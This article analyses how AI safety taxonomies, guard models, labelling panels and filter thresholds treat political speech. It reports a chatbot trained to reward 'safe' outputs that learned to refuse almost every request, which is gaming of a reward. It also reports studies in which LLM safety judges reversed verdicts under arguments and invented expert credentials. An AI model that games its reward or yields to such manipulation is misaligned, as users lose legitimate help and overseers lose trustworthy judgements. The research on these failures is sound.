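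VirbiusGuard's test can hide the effects of its broad definition, because the developer labelled politics in the test examples by the same strict rule. Under this rule a neutral question about politics is unsafe, so a classifier gains accuracy by blocking it. The developer labelled 463 of the 500 examples unsafe. VirbiusGuard's accuracy was 98.2%, against 83.0% for the original Qwen3Guard, and both had a false positive rate of 16.2% (6 of the 37 safe examples). Some of Qwen3Guard's apparent misses may be questions that its own definition permits.

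BeaverTails starts with a broad definition, and its instructions to labellers broaden it further. They list eating dog meat and commenting on singers, the US President or the Chinese government. A safe answer on these subjects is neutral and quotes both sides, and "strong subjective opinions are unsafe". A separate category for violence and abetting crime includes "encouraging users to participate in demonstrations", with no exception for peaceful ones. The instructions treat an answer that invents a Ukrainian presidential election on 6 January 2021 as safe, because factual errors count only when they concern safety, law or morality. Meta's elections rule has roughly the opposite effect, since it can cover false statements about an election but does not cover opinions.

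Alibaba's researchers used BeaverTails to test Qwen3Guard in 2025, so a guard model can still score lower when its classifications differ from the dataset's labels.

A category's definition can also be broader than its name suggests. Google's documentation from November 2025 defined "hate speech" as content that was "rude, disrespectful, or profane", the same words that its source code used for "toxicity" in an older model. By that definition, a programmer who blocked "hate speech" was also blocking rudeness to politicians. The 2026 page limits hate speech to promoting violence or inciting hatred against people because of certain attributes.

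### Six requests under five taxonomies

The six requests below illustrate the differences, assuming a chatbot carries out each one in full. The verdicts are based on the written definitions, including those of the non-political categories, and a real classifier may not follow those definitions. For Gemini, "flagged" means that the content fits a category in the 2025 documentation; whether Google blocked it depended on the threshold the programmer set.

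| Request | Llama Guard 3 | MLCommons | BeaverTails | Gemini API, 2025 | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When do I vote?" (correct answer, no disclaimer) | Permitted | Flagged: no disclaimer | Permitted | Flagged: election query | Permitted |
| "Write a post telling the minister's supporters to vote on the wrong day" | Flagged: false voting information | Flagged: no disclaimer | Flagged: deception | Flagged: election query | Flagged: deliberate falsehood |
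| "Make this post about the minister punchier" | Permitted | Permitted | Flagged: offensive language | Flagged: rudeness | Flagged: insult |
| "Is the government doing a good job?" (answer takes a side) | Permitted | Permitted | Flagged: strong opinion | Permitted | Permitted |
| "Invite my neighbours to a peaceful demonstration" | Permitted | Permitted | Flagged: encourages demonstrating | Permitted | Permitted |
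| "Write a fake news story saying the minister took a bribe" | Flagged: defamation | Flagged: defamation | Flagged: deception | Unclear | Flagged: deliberate falsehood |

All five taxonomies cover the post with the false voting date, but not always because the date is false. Under the MLCommons electoral rule, the post would pass if it ended with advice to check the date. Rules against defamation or deception already cover the fake bribery story, so a political category isn't necessary for it.

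The post about the minister is flagged under three taxonomies, and it would still be flagged if politics were removed from the list of harms, because in each case a rule about rudeness or insults is enough. Llama Guard 3 and MLCommons permit the post because their hate categories protect characteristics such as religion and ethnicity, and neither has a general rule against insults. Their defamation rules might apply if the accusation of lying were provably false. The rule on insults may therefore affect more political speech than the category with "political" in its name.

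### Reasons to include politics

The best argument for putting politics on the list is the one MLCommons made in 2024. Someone who turns up to vote a day late because of a false post has lost their vote, and a correction can't restore it. But this supports a narrow rule like Meta's, not a category for political speech in general.

Even the narrow rule is hard to apply. NVIDIA acknowledges on its page that judging content about elections or defamation may require up-to-date facts, and a classifier's training data won't show that a council moved a polling station last week. MLCommons avoided the problem by checking for a disclaimer, but this means correct answers can fail. Its rules also allow a chatbot to link to an authoritative source, which is probably more useful to a voter than a disclaimer or a refusal.

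Developers also have to obey local law. Germany prohibits Holocaust denial, for example, and China's content rules go much further. Without a suitable category, a developer might put such restrictions under a vague heading like "unethical acts", where outsiders would struggle to find them. People in many countries download the same guard model, so if its general list of harms includes one country's restrictions, a school elsewhere may enforce them without knowing. A separate list for each country, named after the law it implements, would prevent that, though it wouldn't help people living under a repressive law.

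Many businesses have a more ordinary motive for filtering politics. A bank wants its chatbot to talk about accounts, and using a ready-made political category takes less work than writing and testing a rule. But a question can be off-topic without being harmful. The bank could have the chatbot reply "I can only help with banking", which is more honest than calling the customer's message unsafe. Llama Guard takes its written policy from the user, so the bank can write its own rule for off-topic questions. In a related approach to testing, MLCommons treats electoral advice and sexual content as "contextual" hazards, which testers can leave out where they don't matter.

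### Reasons to leave it out

Political categories are often too vague to apply consistently. The BeaverTails definition gives labellers little help, because almost any statement about taxes or immigration could lead to disagreement. A defender of such categories could reply that hate and harassment also have unclear boundaries, which developers clarify with examples. Qwen3Guard shows that a political category can be defined fairly precisely, but the precision is worth much less if the model's labels don't follow the definition, or if the next developer keeps the category's name but not its definition.

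The BeaverTails rule against strong opinions also risks favouring one viewpoint. It covers praise as well as criticism, but it probably restricts critics more, because a government can present its case in the dry language of an official statement, while people with a grievance are more likely to sound angry. The rule also has exceptions for questions deemed settled, such as whether Hitler was a bad person. That example is uncontroversial, but whoever controls the list of settled questions could add others that aren't.

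Dropping the category wouldn't remove this bias. Stranisci and colleagues describe a sentence from the web that accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as part of a voter drive. None of the four training-data filters flagged it, but all three guard models did, including Llama Guard 3, whose only political category concerns electoral procedures. A model can remove partisan speech under almost any category, and a separate political category makes at least some of those removals easier to count.

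The study's two student reviewers wanted to keep 54 sentences because they expressed political viewpoints and to remove 17 because of politically slanted framing. Showing whether the guard models treat the parties differently would take matching sentences about each party, so one sentence about Democrats isn't enough.

Including politics in a safety test can also encourage refusals. The early MLCommons paper warned that refusing harmless requests can lead to censorship. Its researchers had suitable prompts for measuring such refusals but lacked the resources to do so. The later rules accept a refusal on electoral matters, so a model that refuses to tell people when to vote loses no points on that part of the test. The obvious remedy is to score harmless political requests separately, as Anthropic does with benign requests in general.

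### What human-rights law requires

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a treaty with more than 170 member states, protects freedom of expression. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) interprets this protection as covering political discourse and comment on public affairs. Even deeply offensive speech is covered, though states may restrict some of it.

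A restriction on speech must be set out in law, precisely enough for people to know what they may say, and it can't give officials unlimited discretion. It must protect one of the interests the treaty lists: other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. It must also be necessary and proportionate. The Committee adds that states may never use these grounds to silence advocacy of multi-party democracy or human rights.

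Protecting the right to vote can be a legitimate aim. The Committee says states may protect voters from intimidation or coercion but must not impede political debate, including calls to boycott a non-compulsory vote. A rule against false polling dates could plausibly meet this standard, but a rule against all "election-related queries" would have difficulty doing so, because it would cover a leaflet calling for a boycott as well as a question about opening hours. The BeaverTails definition would probably fail for imprecision alone, since nobody can predict which subjects might cause disagreement.

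The main reply is that the treaty binds states, and a company that declines to write a leaflet isn't jailing anyone for handing it out. The user can write it themselves or try another chatbot. This is a good reason not to call every refusal a human-rights violation, but it is weaker when a government orders the refusals, because the government must then meet the tests itself. The Committee also says that states must protect people from private acts that would impair free expression, so far as the treaty's rights can apply between private parties. It is unclear how far this duty applies to chatbots.

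A developer can still use the tests voluntarily. Before adding a political category, it can ask whether users would be able to predict what the rule forbids, which specific harm the rule prevents, and whether a narrower rule would be enough. Meta's elections category does reasonably well on these questions. Qwen3Guard's definition does well on falsehood but less well on "social harm", because that term could mean almost anything.

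A more practical objection is that putting politics on the list could reduce trust in safety work. If a company blocks ordinary political discussion and cites safety, users may conclude that "safety" means protecting the company or promoting its politics. They may then be less inclined to believe the company when it restricts help with biological weapons. The best reply is that users would also lose trust in a company whose chatbot helped to spread false voting information. Most users will never read a taxonomy, so their opinion probably depends more on which requests the chatbot refuses and how it explains its refusals. The evidence on both sides is mostly anecdotal, but a company can easily reduce the risk by not describing off-topic or legally restricted requests as unsafe.

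### A topic label without a verdict

As a compromise, a developer could label text as political without calling it harmful. A bank could use the label to redirect customers, and a researcher could use it to check whether a filter removes political posts more often than other posts. The developer would keep a separate, narrow rule for false voting information.

Many guard models have no separate output for such a label. Llama Guard 3 first outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists categories only after "unsafe". If a developer adds "politics" to the categories, the model can report the topic only by calling the text unsafe. Google's civic integrity filter had the same flaw. Its documentation described a topic, but the software rated the probability that content in each category was "unsafe", which makes little sense for a query about polling hours. A topic label needs its own output field, which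 the model fills in whether or not the text breaks a rule.

Even then, people who use the label may treat "controversial" as "unsafe". Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label was meant to leave room for different policies. But in one training experiment, Alibaba's own researchers rewarded a chatbot only when Qwen3Guard judged its output "safe", so a "controversial" answer earned no more than an unsafe one. VirbiusGuard's instructions also count both "controversial" and "unsafe" as a positive result. Software often has to either block or allow a message, and a cautious programmer will tend to block anything that isn't clearly safe.

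Somebody also has to decide what counts as politics. A complaint about late buses might not count, but it probably does once the author blames the minister, and a discussion of drivers' pay could go either way. If a developer's examples of politics are mostly protests and strikes, with few official announcements, the label will identify posts by the government's critics more reliably than posts by its supporters. A more accurate label would fix that imbalance, but it would also help anyone who wanted to remove political posts find them.

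## Choosing the labellers and settling their disagreements

A developer with a definition and a list of harms still needs labelled examples, and labellers often disagree about the same post. Most classifiers learn from a single "true" label per example, so the developer has to turn several opinions into one. Who the developer asks and how it combines their answers can decide whether a classifier treats an angry political post as toxic.

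### From several opinions to one label

The usual method is a majority vote, or the median (the middle rating) when labellers use a scale. Suppose two people call a post extremely toxic and three call it not at all toxic. The median is "not at all toxic", so the classifier gets the same label as it would for a post that all five considered harmless. Using the highest rating instead would preserve the objection, but then one easily offended labeller could get any post labelled toxic.

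Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, measured how much disagreement there is to discard. They recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked each to rate 20 comments drawn from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale. Five people rated each comment. In an earlier trial of three words for the task, people read "toxic" more broadly than "hateful" or "offensive". About a tenth of those asked about "toxic" looked for off-topic or unconstructive comments, which nobody mentioned for "hateful".

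All five labellers gave the same rating to only 15% of comments. This overstates the conflict somewhat, because choosing "slightly" over "moderately" counts as disagreement and the researchers deliberately included many comments that were likely to divide people. Still, at least one labeller saw some toxicity in 72% of the comments whose final label, the median rating, was "not at all toxic". One tweet that sharply divided labellers was a sarcastic reply about free college, loan forgiveness and slavery.

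When all five of a comment's labellers saw some toxicity in it, they chose identical reasons, such as insult or threat, only 0.4% of the time. Labellers would have hidden from their own view only 37% of the comments they rated at least slightly toxic, and 30% of labellers would never have removed a comment from a platform. A developer that deletes everything labelled toxic from its training data therefore removes more than many labellers would.

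### Who is on the panel

Kumar and colleagues estimated how a labeller's background affected the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding other traits constant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. Odds 1.64 times as high would raise a labeller's flagging rate from 20% of comments to about 29%. People who had been targets of toxic content also flagged more, while those who had only seen it flagged less, perhaps because they had got used to it.

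Politics seemed to matter much less. Conservatives and liberals had almost the same odds of flagging a comment, and independents' odds were about 10% lower than liberals'. But these figures measure only how often each group flags comments. The odds for liberals and conservatives would still match if they flagged equal numbers of different comments.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) compared labellers' beliefs with their ratings of particular kinds of post. Labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American Vernacular English toxic. A count of total flags could miss this pattern because the two tendencies partly cancel out.

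The make-up of a panel can therefore decide a label. In an invented case, a forum post reads, "The rich are leeches, and we should tax them until they squeal." In group A, 20% of people call it toxic, and in group B, 80% do. If 70% of the panel comes from group A, the share calling it toxic is:

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%

The majority label is "not toxic". If only 30% of the panel comes from group A, the share is:

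0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 80% = 62%

The label is now "toxic", though nobody has changed their mind. The developer may simply have recruited through a different website.

When a panel is small, its verdict depends partly on chance. Five labellers drawn at random from a large pool that is 70% group A will still produce a "toxic" majority about 28% of the time. In a pilot, Kumar and colleagues found that the average of five ratings was close to the average of ten for 78% of comments. Using five is a sensible compromise on cost, but more labellers could noticeably change the result for about a fifth of comments.

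### Three ways to combine the answers

The table applies three methods to the post about the rich.

| Method | Panel 70% A | Panel 30% A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not toxic (38%) | Toxic (62%) |
| Weighted panel, equal influence for A and B | Tie (50%) | Tie (50%) |
| Whole distribution, recorded by group | 20% of A, 80% of B | 20% of A, 80% of B |

A weighted panel corrects for uneven recruitment by counting some answers more heavily. If a panel has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, the developer can give the groups equal influence by weighting each answer from group A by 50/70, or 0.71, and each answer from group B by 50/30, or 1.67. The label then depends on the choice of weights rather than on how many people were recruited from each group. The developer could choose weights to match the national population, the forum's users or the people the post describes, and these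 might produce different labels.

Weighting also requires the developer to know which differences between people affect their ratings. Kumar and colleagues found no single trait or experience that determined how people rated comments, so a panel balanced by age and sex could still be lopsided in its views on wealth. If only three panel members belong to a group, giving them large weights mostly magnifies their individual quirks.

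Keeping the whole distribution means storing every answer, ideally with some information about who gave it. A classifier can then learn to predict how many people in each group would object. This method is more expensive because it needs more labellers per post, and some labellers may not want to tell an employer about their politics or religion. The developer must still decide whether the filter keeps or drops each post, but can do so after the labelling, knowing which posts are disputed, and can change the decision without hiring new labellers. For political posts this seems worth it, because a majority label makes a deeply disputed post look the same as one that everybody dislikes.

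Kumar and colleagues also tuned a classifier's threshold to each participant's ratings instead of a common verdict, and reported an average accuracy gain of 86%. Tuning it to demographic groups improved accuracy by only 22%, which suggests that a group's average is a poor guide to its individual members. Personal tuning suits a social media feed, where one user can hide a post that another wants to read. It is much less useful for filtering training data, because a developer usually trains one model for everybody and has to decide once whether to keep a post.

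Other researchers have tried to reduce disagreement by giving labellers more detailed rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of them practised on 100 posts, agreed on rules for hard cases and then labelled separately. The two disagreed on 314 posts, or about 8%, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats, and a third researcher settled these disputes.

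This is far less disagreement than among the Mechanical Turk workers, but the comparison isn't fair, because the researchers had written the rules together and a quarter of the posts came from organisations that rarely post anything harmful. Among 1,000 posts drawn at random, the researchers initially disagreed on 31, more than the roughly 27 they eventually labelled unsafe. Detailed rules also shift power from the labellers to whoever writes them, since labellers who follow them closely largely apply the rule-writers' judgement.

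### Models as labellers

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so many developers now have models do much of it. Alibaba trained its guard model Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples, including human-labelled and machine-written ones. To label the rest, the company's researchers had several Qwen models label each example and combined the results by vote, using a small set of human labels as a reference. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 against human labels.

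A vote among models from one company is less informative than a vote among people with different backgrounds, because the models probably share much of their training data and methods and so may make the same mistakes. If they all label insults to officials as unsafe, the unanimous vote will make the label look very reliable. The human reference set could expose the problem, but only if it contains enough insults to officials and its labellers labelled them differently from the models.

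Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", also came from models. The researchers split the training data into two halves and used each half to train a strict model and a loose one, by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't been trained on. If the strict and loose models labelled an example differently, the researchers labelled it "controversial". They then used another Qwen model to help correct errors in the labels.

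The "controversial" label therefore marks examples where changing the training mix changed the verdict. People may often disagree about these examples too, but the label doesn't measure that disagreement. If both models flagged the post about the rich, it would be labelled "unsafe" rather than "controversial", even if the public were evenly divided on it.

Anyone using Qwen3Guard has to choose whether to count the middle label, "controversial", as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table gives F1 scores for the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, on three public test sets of prompts.

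| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.689 | 0.828 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| Aegis | 0.914 | 0.760 |

The model gives the same three-way verdicts in both modes, so the difference must come from how each test set labels borderline prompts. Aegis seems to count many of them as unsafe, while ToxicChat and OpenAI's set count more as safe. Alibaba's researchers also conclude that the test sets follow different policies.

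Alibaba reports an average F1 of 0.900 for this version across seven English test sets of prompts, ahead of every rival, but that figure uses whichever mode, strict or loose, scored better on each set. With one mode throughout, the average is 0.862 for strict and 0.863 for loose, just below the 0.870 of a rival, PolyGuard. The 0.900 is a reasonable figure for a company that knows which mode fits its policy, but a company that has to guess should expect something closer to the lower averages.

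Alibaba's researchers also used Qwen3Guard's labels to train a small chatbot. When they rewarded it only for "safe" answers, the share of requests it refused rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so many of those refusals were appropriate, but refusing is also the easiest way to get a "safe" label from a model that checks only for harm. When the researchers added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and an independent guard model still classified 98.1% of the answers as safe.

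### Two instructions about politicians

Models that label text usually work from a written instruction, and two instructions published in 2026 differ on how to treat harsh talk about politicians. Under the one in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026), mockery of a politician, party or legislature "is not exempt" from the toxic label. Its worked examples apply both the toxic and insulting labels to a comment that calls a legislature "do nothing" and its plan a "stupid publicity stunt", and to one that describes Donald Trump as "in way over his head" with "childish bluster". A joke about building a prison wing for wayward politicians gets no label. The instruction also includes a warning against labelling a statement just because it is political.

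The researchers produced this text with software that repeatedly rewrote an instruction to help a small model reproduce the labels in Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites that crowd workers had labelled. They applied a label if its score in the dataset reached 0.5, which in effect means a majority vote. The rule about mockery is therefore a machine-written approximation of the crowd's labelling habits, which no policy team wrote and nobody had to defend as a policy.

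It is only a rough account of those habits. On average, instructions optimised in this way from 200 examples raised the model's F1, which ignores the order of the labels, from 0.61 to 0.66. Methods that learned strings of numbers instead of readable rules from the same examples reached 0.73 and 0.74. The crowd's labels evidently contain patterns that the written rules miss, and the software may have generalised too much from a few comments about politicians.

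The other instruction comes from Majumdar and colleagues. Its rule on intolerance permits political criticism and commentary on ideas, "even harsh or provocative", unless they attack people for a protected identity. Its rule on rudeness permits harsh language that makes a substantive criticism and isn't intended as an attack. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers based these passages partly on the company's transparency report, and the moderators may apply different rules.

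The post calling the transport minister a "lying parasite" would almost certainly be toxic and insulting under the Civil Comments instruction. It isn't intolerant under the Bluesky instruction, but it may be rude, depending on whether the labeller reads it as a criticism of the minister's honesty or an attack on the minister.

### How well models follow a written policy

Majumdar and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models could apply Bluesky's policy to its posts. On the random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.60 when given the full policy, and the best openly available models had 0.52. Bluesky's own moderation system had 0.22, mainly because it missed most of the posts the researchers considered unsafe. But the researchers considered 45% of the posts Gemini flagged to be safe. The random set contained fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so a few different decisions would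 noticeably change all these scores.

Models that received only the names and short descriptions of the labels flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. This is encouraging for protecting political speech, since it suggests that models apply written exceptions. It also means that a model given only a heading such as "rude content" is likely to flag much more than the policy's author intended.

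The exceptions didn't settle every case. Google's Gemma 4 labelled some posts rude that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 labelled safe. When the researchers asked for supporting passages, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers independently reviewed these cases and agreed on the better decision in only 40% of them. Whether a harsh post stays up can therefore depend on which part of the policy a model applies, and people may not agree that either choice is wrong.

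Guard models did worse than general-purpose ones. Meta's Llama Guard 4, using its own taxonomy, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, against 0.44 for the general model it was built from. It also flagged 15% of posts from verified accounts of news outlets, universities, governments and similar organisations. The researchers considered none of those posts unsafe. Some of the gap is unsurprising, because Llama Guard applied a different list of harms.

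But giving it Bluesky's policy raised its F1 only to 0.24, and it still flagged about 4% of the organisations' posts. Shieldstral, a newer guard model designed to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts. A bank that writes its own rule for a guard model, as Llama Guard allows, should therefore test whether the model follows it, even if the model was designed to accept different policies.

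Showing a model past decisions worked about as well as giving it detailed rules. With ten typical examples for each label, Gemini had an F1 of 0.59, but labelling cost 2.7 times as much. If past moderators were harsher on one political party, the model would learn that habit from their decisions, and there would be no written rule for an outsider to object to.

The correct answers in all these tests are the judgements of three researchers. They acknowledge that labels from expert moderators would strengthen the tests, particularly for political content.

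### Whether a claimed expert can change the verdict

A model may change its verdict when someone argues with it. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta asked nine models from four companies to judge borderline items, then challenged each verdict repeatedly, for up to ten turns. Sometimes they gave only an argument for the opposite verdict, and sometimes they attributed an argument to a content safety expert with 15 years of experience.

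When the models gave yes-or-no toxicity judgements, the argument alone changed 14.4% of verdicts, and adding an expert's credentials raised this to 16.7%. When they rated toxicity from 1 to 5, the version with the expert was slightly less effective, at 10.0% against 11.7%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from contradicting the models with an argument, with the credentials adding little. Just asking "Are you sure?" changed 18.8% of the yes-or-no verdicts.

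The expert had more influence when the models judged answers to political questions. When asked whether an answer hedged, the models changed 39.1% of their verdicts when given the expert's argument and 30.1% when given the plain one. When asked whether an answer refused the request, they changed 40.7% and 36.0%. An unsupported claim of expertise might affect a test of a chatbot's political behaviour more than a judgement of a single toxic comment, though these results come from only 50 pairs of prompts.

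The researchers chose difficult items, which raises the rates. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the expert changed 12.4% of verdicts, compared with 20.3% on the difficult sample. The researchers didn't put people under the same pressure, so it is unclear whether models change their verdicts more easily than human labellers do.

Other tactics worked better, such as presenting three invented reviewers, each with an argument, which changed 25.1% of the yes-or-no toxicity verdicts. In another test, three models were each used to write fresh replies to the judge's answers, and at least one of them succeeded on 68.6% of items. Where the datasets had reference labels, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure moved the label away from the reference, so these changes usually made the labels worse.

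Many labelling systems use a single verdict with no further exchange, so most of this pressure won't arise there, but it matters for appeals. If a company lets users contest a removal by arguing with a model, organised campaigners can keep trying until the model reverses the decision, while someone who wrote a single post may give up after one attempt. Starting each appeal in a fresh conversation and limiting the number of replies would make it harder to win through persistence.

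The size of the majority among the nine models before any argument began was a better predictor of which verdicts would change than asking one model the same question repeatedly. In one safety dataset, the three invented reviewers changed 37.0% of verdicts on items that had divided human labellers, compared with 26.6% on items where the labellers had been unanimous. A developer could use disagreement among models from different companies to choose which posts to send to a varied human panel.

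## Setting the threshold and measuring what is removed by accident

After training a classifier on labelled examples, the developer has to choose a threshold, the score above which text is flagged. A low threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless text, and a high one flags less of both. Only a classifier that scored every toxic message above every harmless one would avoid this tradeoff, and nobody has built one. A filter can therefore remove a good deal of political speech even if everyone who worked on it was indifferent to politics.

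### An invented filter

Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 messages, of which 100,000 are political. It catches 80% of toxic messages, whatever their subject. It also flags 4% of harmless political messages but only 1% of other harmless messages, perhaps because political arguments contain more words like "kill" and "racist".

| | Political | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
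| Toxic and flagged | 4,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| Harmless messages | 95,000 | 885,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmless but flagged | 3,800 | 8,850 | 12,650 |

Political messages make up 10% of all messages but 30% of the false positives (3,800 of 12,650). The developer might never notice, because the overall false positive rate is only 1.3%.

Raising the threshold wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose a higher one halves both false positive rates, to 2% and 0.5%, but lowers the share of toxic messages caught to 60%. The filter now wrongly flags 6,325 messages, half as many as before, but misses 8,000 toxic ones instead of 4,000. Political messages still make up 30% of those wrongly flagged.

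The developer could instead set a separate, higher threshold for political messages. If that lowered the false positive rate for these messages to 1%, the filter would wrongly flag 950 of them rather than 3,800. But it would also miss more abuse in political messages, including abuse aimed at candidates and activists.

### When Meta moved its thresholds

After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the threshold of a classifier for violent and graphic content in posts from Israel and Gaza, according to the *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision issued that December by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta accepted more mistaken removals in order to miss less of this content. Lowering the threshold of a classifier for toxic language involves the same trade-off.

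Meta's software then removed an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, at or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. The caption condemned the attack, and Meta later accepted that the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen. The user appealed, but the software rejected the appeal because the classifier's confidence score was high. The Oversight Board pointed out that no person had looked at the video at either stage. The Board thought the lower threshold might have made matters worse, but with such a high score, the software might have removed the video under the old threshold too.

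In January 2025, by contrast, Meta relaxed its rules and cut back automated enforcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by half, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a fall of more than 75%. Meta also said that the prevalence of rule-breaking content had barely changed in most areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* described the exceptions, including bullying and harassment.

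These figures, which make the change look almost harmless, are hard to interpret. Meta had loosened its hate speech policy, so some posts that used to count as violations no longer did. A company that removes fewer posts will also remove fewer by mistake, even if its accuracy stays the same. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers a much more alarming estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that probably wasn't counting the same things as Meta.

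### Whose harmless text gets flagged

The 4% and 1% in the example are invented, and real error rates for political text are scarce. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) provide some of the nearest evidence in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*. They tested five moderation services on about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and about 23,700 longer ones, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode had an age rating suitable for young teenagers.

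For each service, the researchers read 50 harmless short texts that it had flagged or scored highly. Politics came up in 42 of the texts for OpenAI, 35 for Anthropic's Claude, 26 for Llama Guard, 25 for Google and 6 for Perspective. The researchers had given Claude a moderation prompt that Anthropic publishes. Perspective's mistakes more often involved coarse language that wasn't aimed at anyone.

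These counts don't give a false positive rate for politics. The researchers counted any mention of a political figure, system or ideology, and such mentions are common in comment sections. If most of the harmless comments were political, most of the mistakes would be on political comments, even if the filter was no more likely to err on them. Google's results have another problem. Its service has categories for subjects such as politics, health and religion, and the researchers used each text's highest score in any category, so a text may have scored highly just for being about politics.

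In the main part of the study, the researchers took nine identity groups and divided the false positive rate for texts about each group by the rate for all texts. A ratio of 2 means the service wrongly flags harmless text about the group twice as often as harmless text in general. The table gives the worst ratio for each service that returns a yes-or-no flag.

| Service | Short texts | Longer texts |
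|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Non-Christian religions: 2.19 | Men: 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White people: 2.33 | Non-Christian religions: 2.35 |
| Claude with a moderation prompt | White people: 1.97 | Men: 2.96 |

On the longer texts, the overall false positive rates were 3% for OpenAI, 6% for Llama Guard and 8% for Claude. Claude wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts about men. This may be due to violent content rather than the identity itself, since violence was the most common theme among the wrongly flagged plot summaries and films about men may contain more of it. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the two explanations.

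A dataset of short template phrases gives a cleaner test, because only the identity word changes, as in "hug gay" and "hug male". On these phrases, OpenAI's ratio was at or near zero for most groups, but 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for straight ones. OpenAI had trained its classifier on similar templates, so training aimed at a known bias seems to work for some words and not others.

Stranisci and colleagues found larger gaps on web text. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, and 95.9% of those that mentioned Central Americans. However, every sentence in this comparison had already triggered at least one of four training-data filters, and 99.3% of the Central American ones contained a word from a list of sexual terms. Many of those were probably sexual advertising, so the 95.9% figure is weak evidence of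 how Llama Guard would treat a news report from Honduras.

### What goes missing with toxic posts

A filter that made no mistakes could still change political debate, because people discuss some subjects more angrily than others. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured this effect on 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of American Twitter users. They used a language model to turn each tweet into 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that tweets with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then removed the tweets that Perspective scored above a threshold and measured how much the whole collection had changed, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

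D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln [det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings before and after the removal. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are matrices that describe how widely the embeddings spread around those averages, and Σ is the mean of Σ₁ and Σ₂. D is zero if nothing changes. The first term increases when the average embedding changes, and the second increases when the spread changes.

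Removing tweets at random had no visible effect on D. Removing the tweets with toxicity scores above 0.8, about 3% of the total, raised D about as much as deleting 4 of the 67 topics at random. Deleting four topics removed about 6% of the tweets, so the toxicity filter raised D roughly twice as much per tweet removed. About 96% of the change came from the second term, and the remaining tweets were less varied.

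The comparison with four topics describes the size of the effect, but no topic disappeared entirely. The topic of insults to political figures lost the largest share of its tweets, and the topics of racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter also lost large shares.

Toxic wording explains part of these results, but not all of them. Swear words affect an embedding, so D could rise when a filter removes swearing, even if no opinion is lost. Habibi and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite every tweet that scored above 0.5, keeping the message but dropping the toxic language. The average toxicity score fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and replacing the tweets with these rewrites changed the collection less than removing them did. Second, they compared the original tweets with the rewrites to find the directions in the embeddings that correspond to toxic wording, and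 removed those directions. Filtering out the toxic tweets still changed what was left, though somewhat less than before.

Both tests depend on the rewrites preserving the message, but some rewrites don't. One tweet called the Prophet Muhammad a murderer and worse, and the rewrite says only that people have described him in various ways, some controversial. Another tweet sarcastically thanked the Auschwitz museum for its "hospitality" to Jews. The rewrite keeps the sarcasm and the pro-Hitler hashtag but removes the obscenity, so it is more polite but about as hateful. Rewriting helped least with the most toxic tweets, many of which contained little besides the insult.

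D measures how much a discussion changed, but not whether the change was bad. It would rise even if the missing 3% were all threats. The researchers also assumed that the removals would not change how anyone behaved, but some people might return to a discussion once the abuse was gone.

### Filtering the training data

The threshold matters even more when filtering training data, because a developer can discard a large part of the web with a single setting. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a web dataset, and again on versions of that dataset filtered at three Perspective thresholds. The last column of the table gives the share of non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that led to a toxic continuation.

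| Threshold | Documents kept | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
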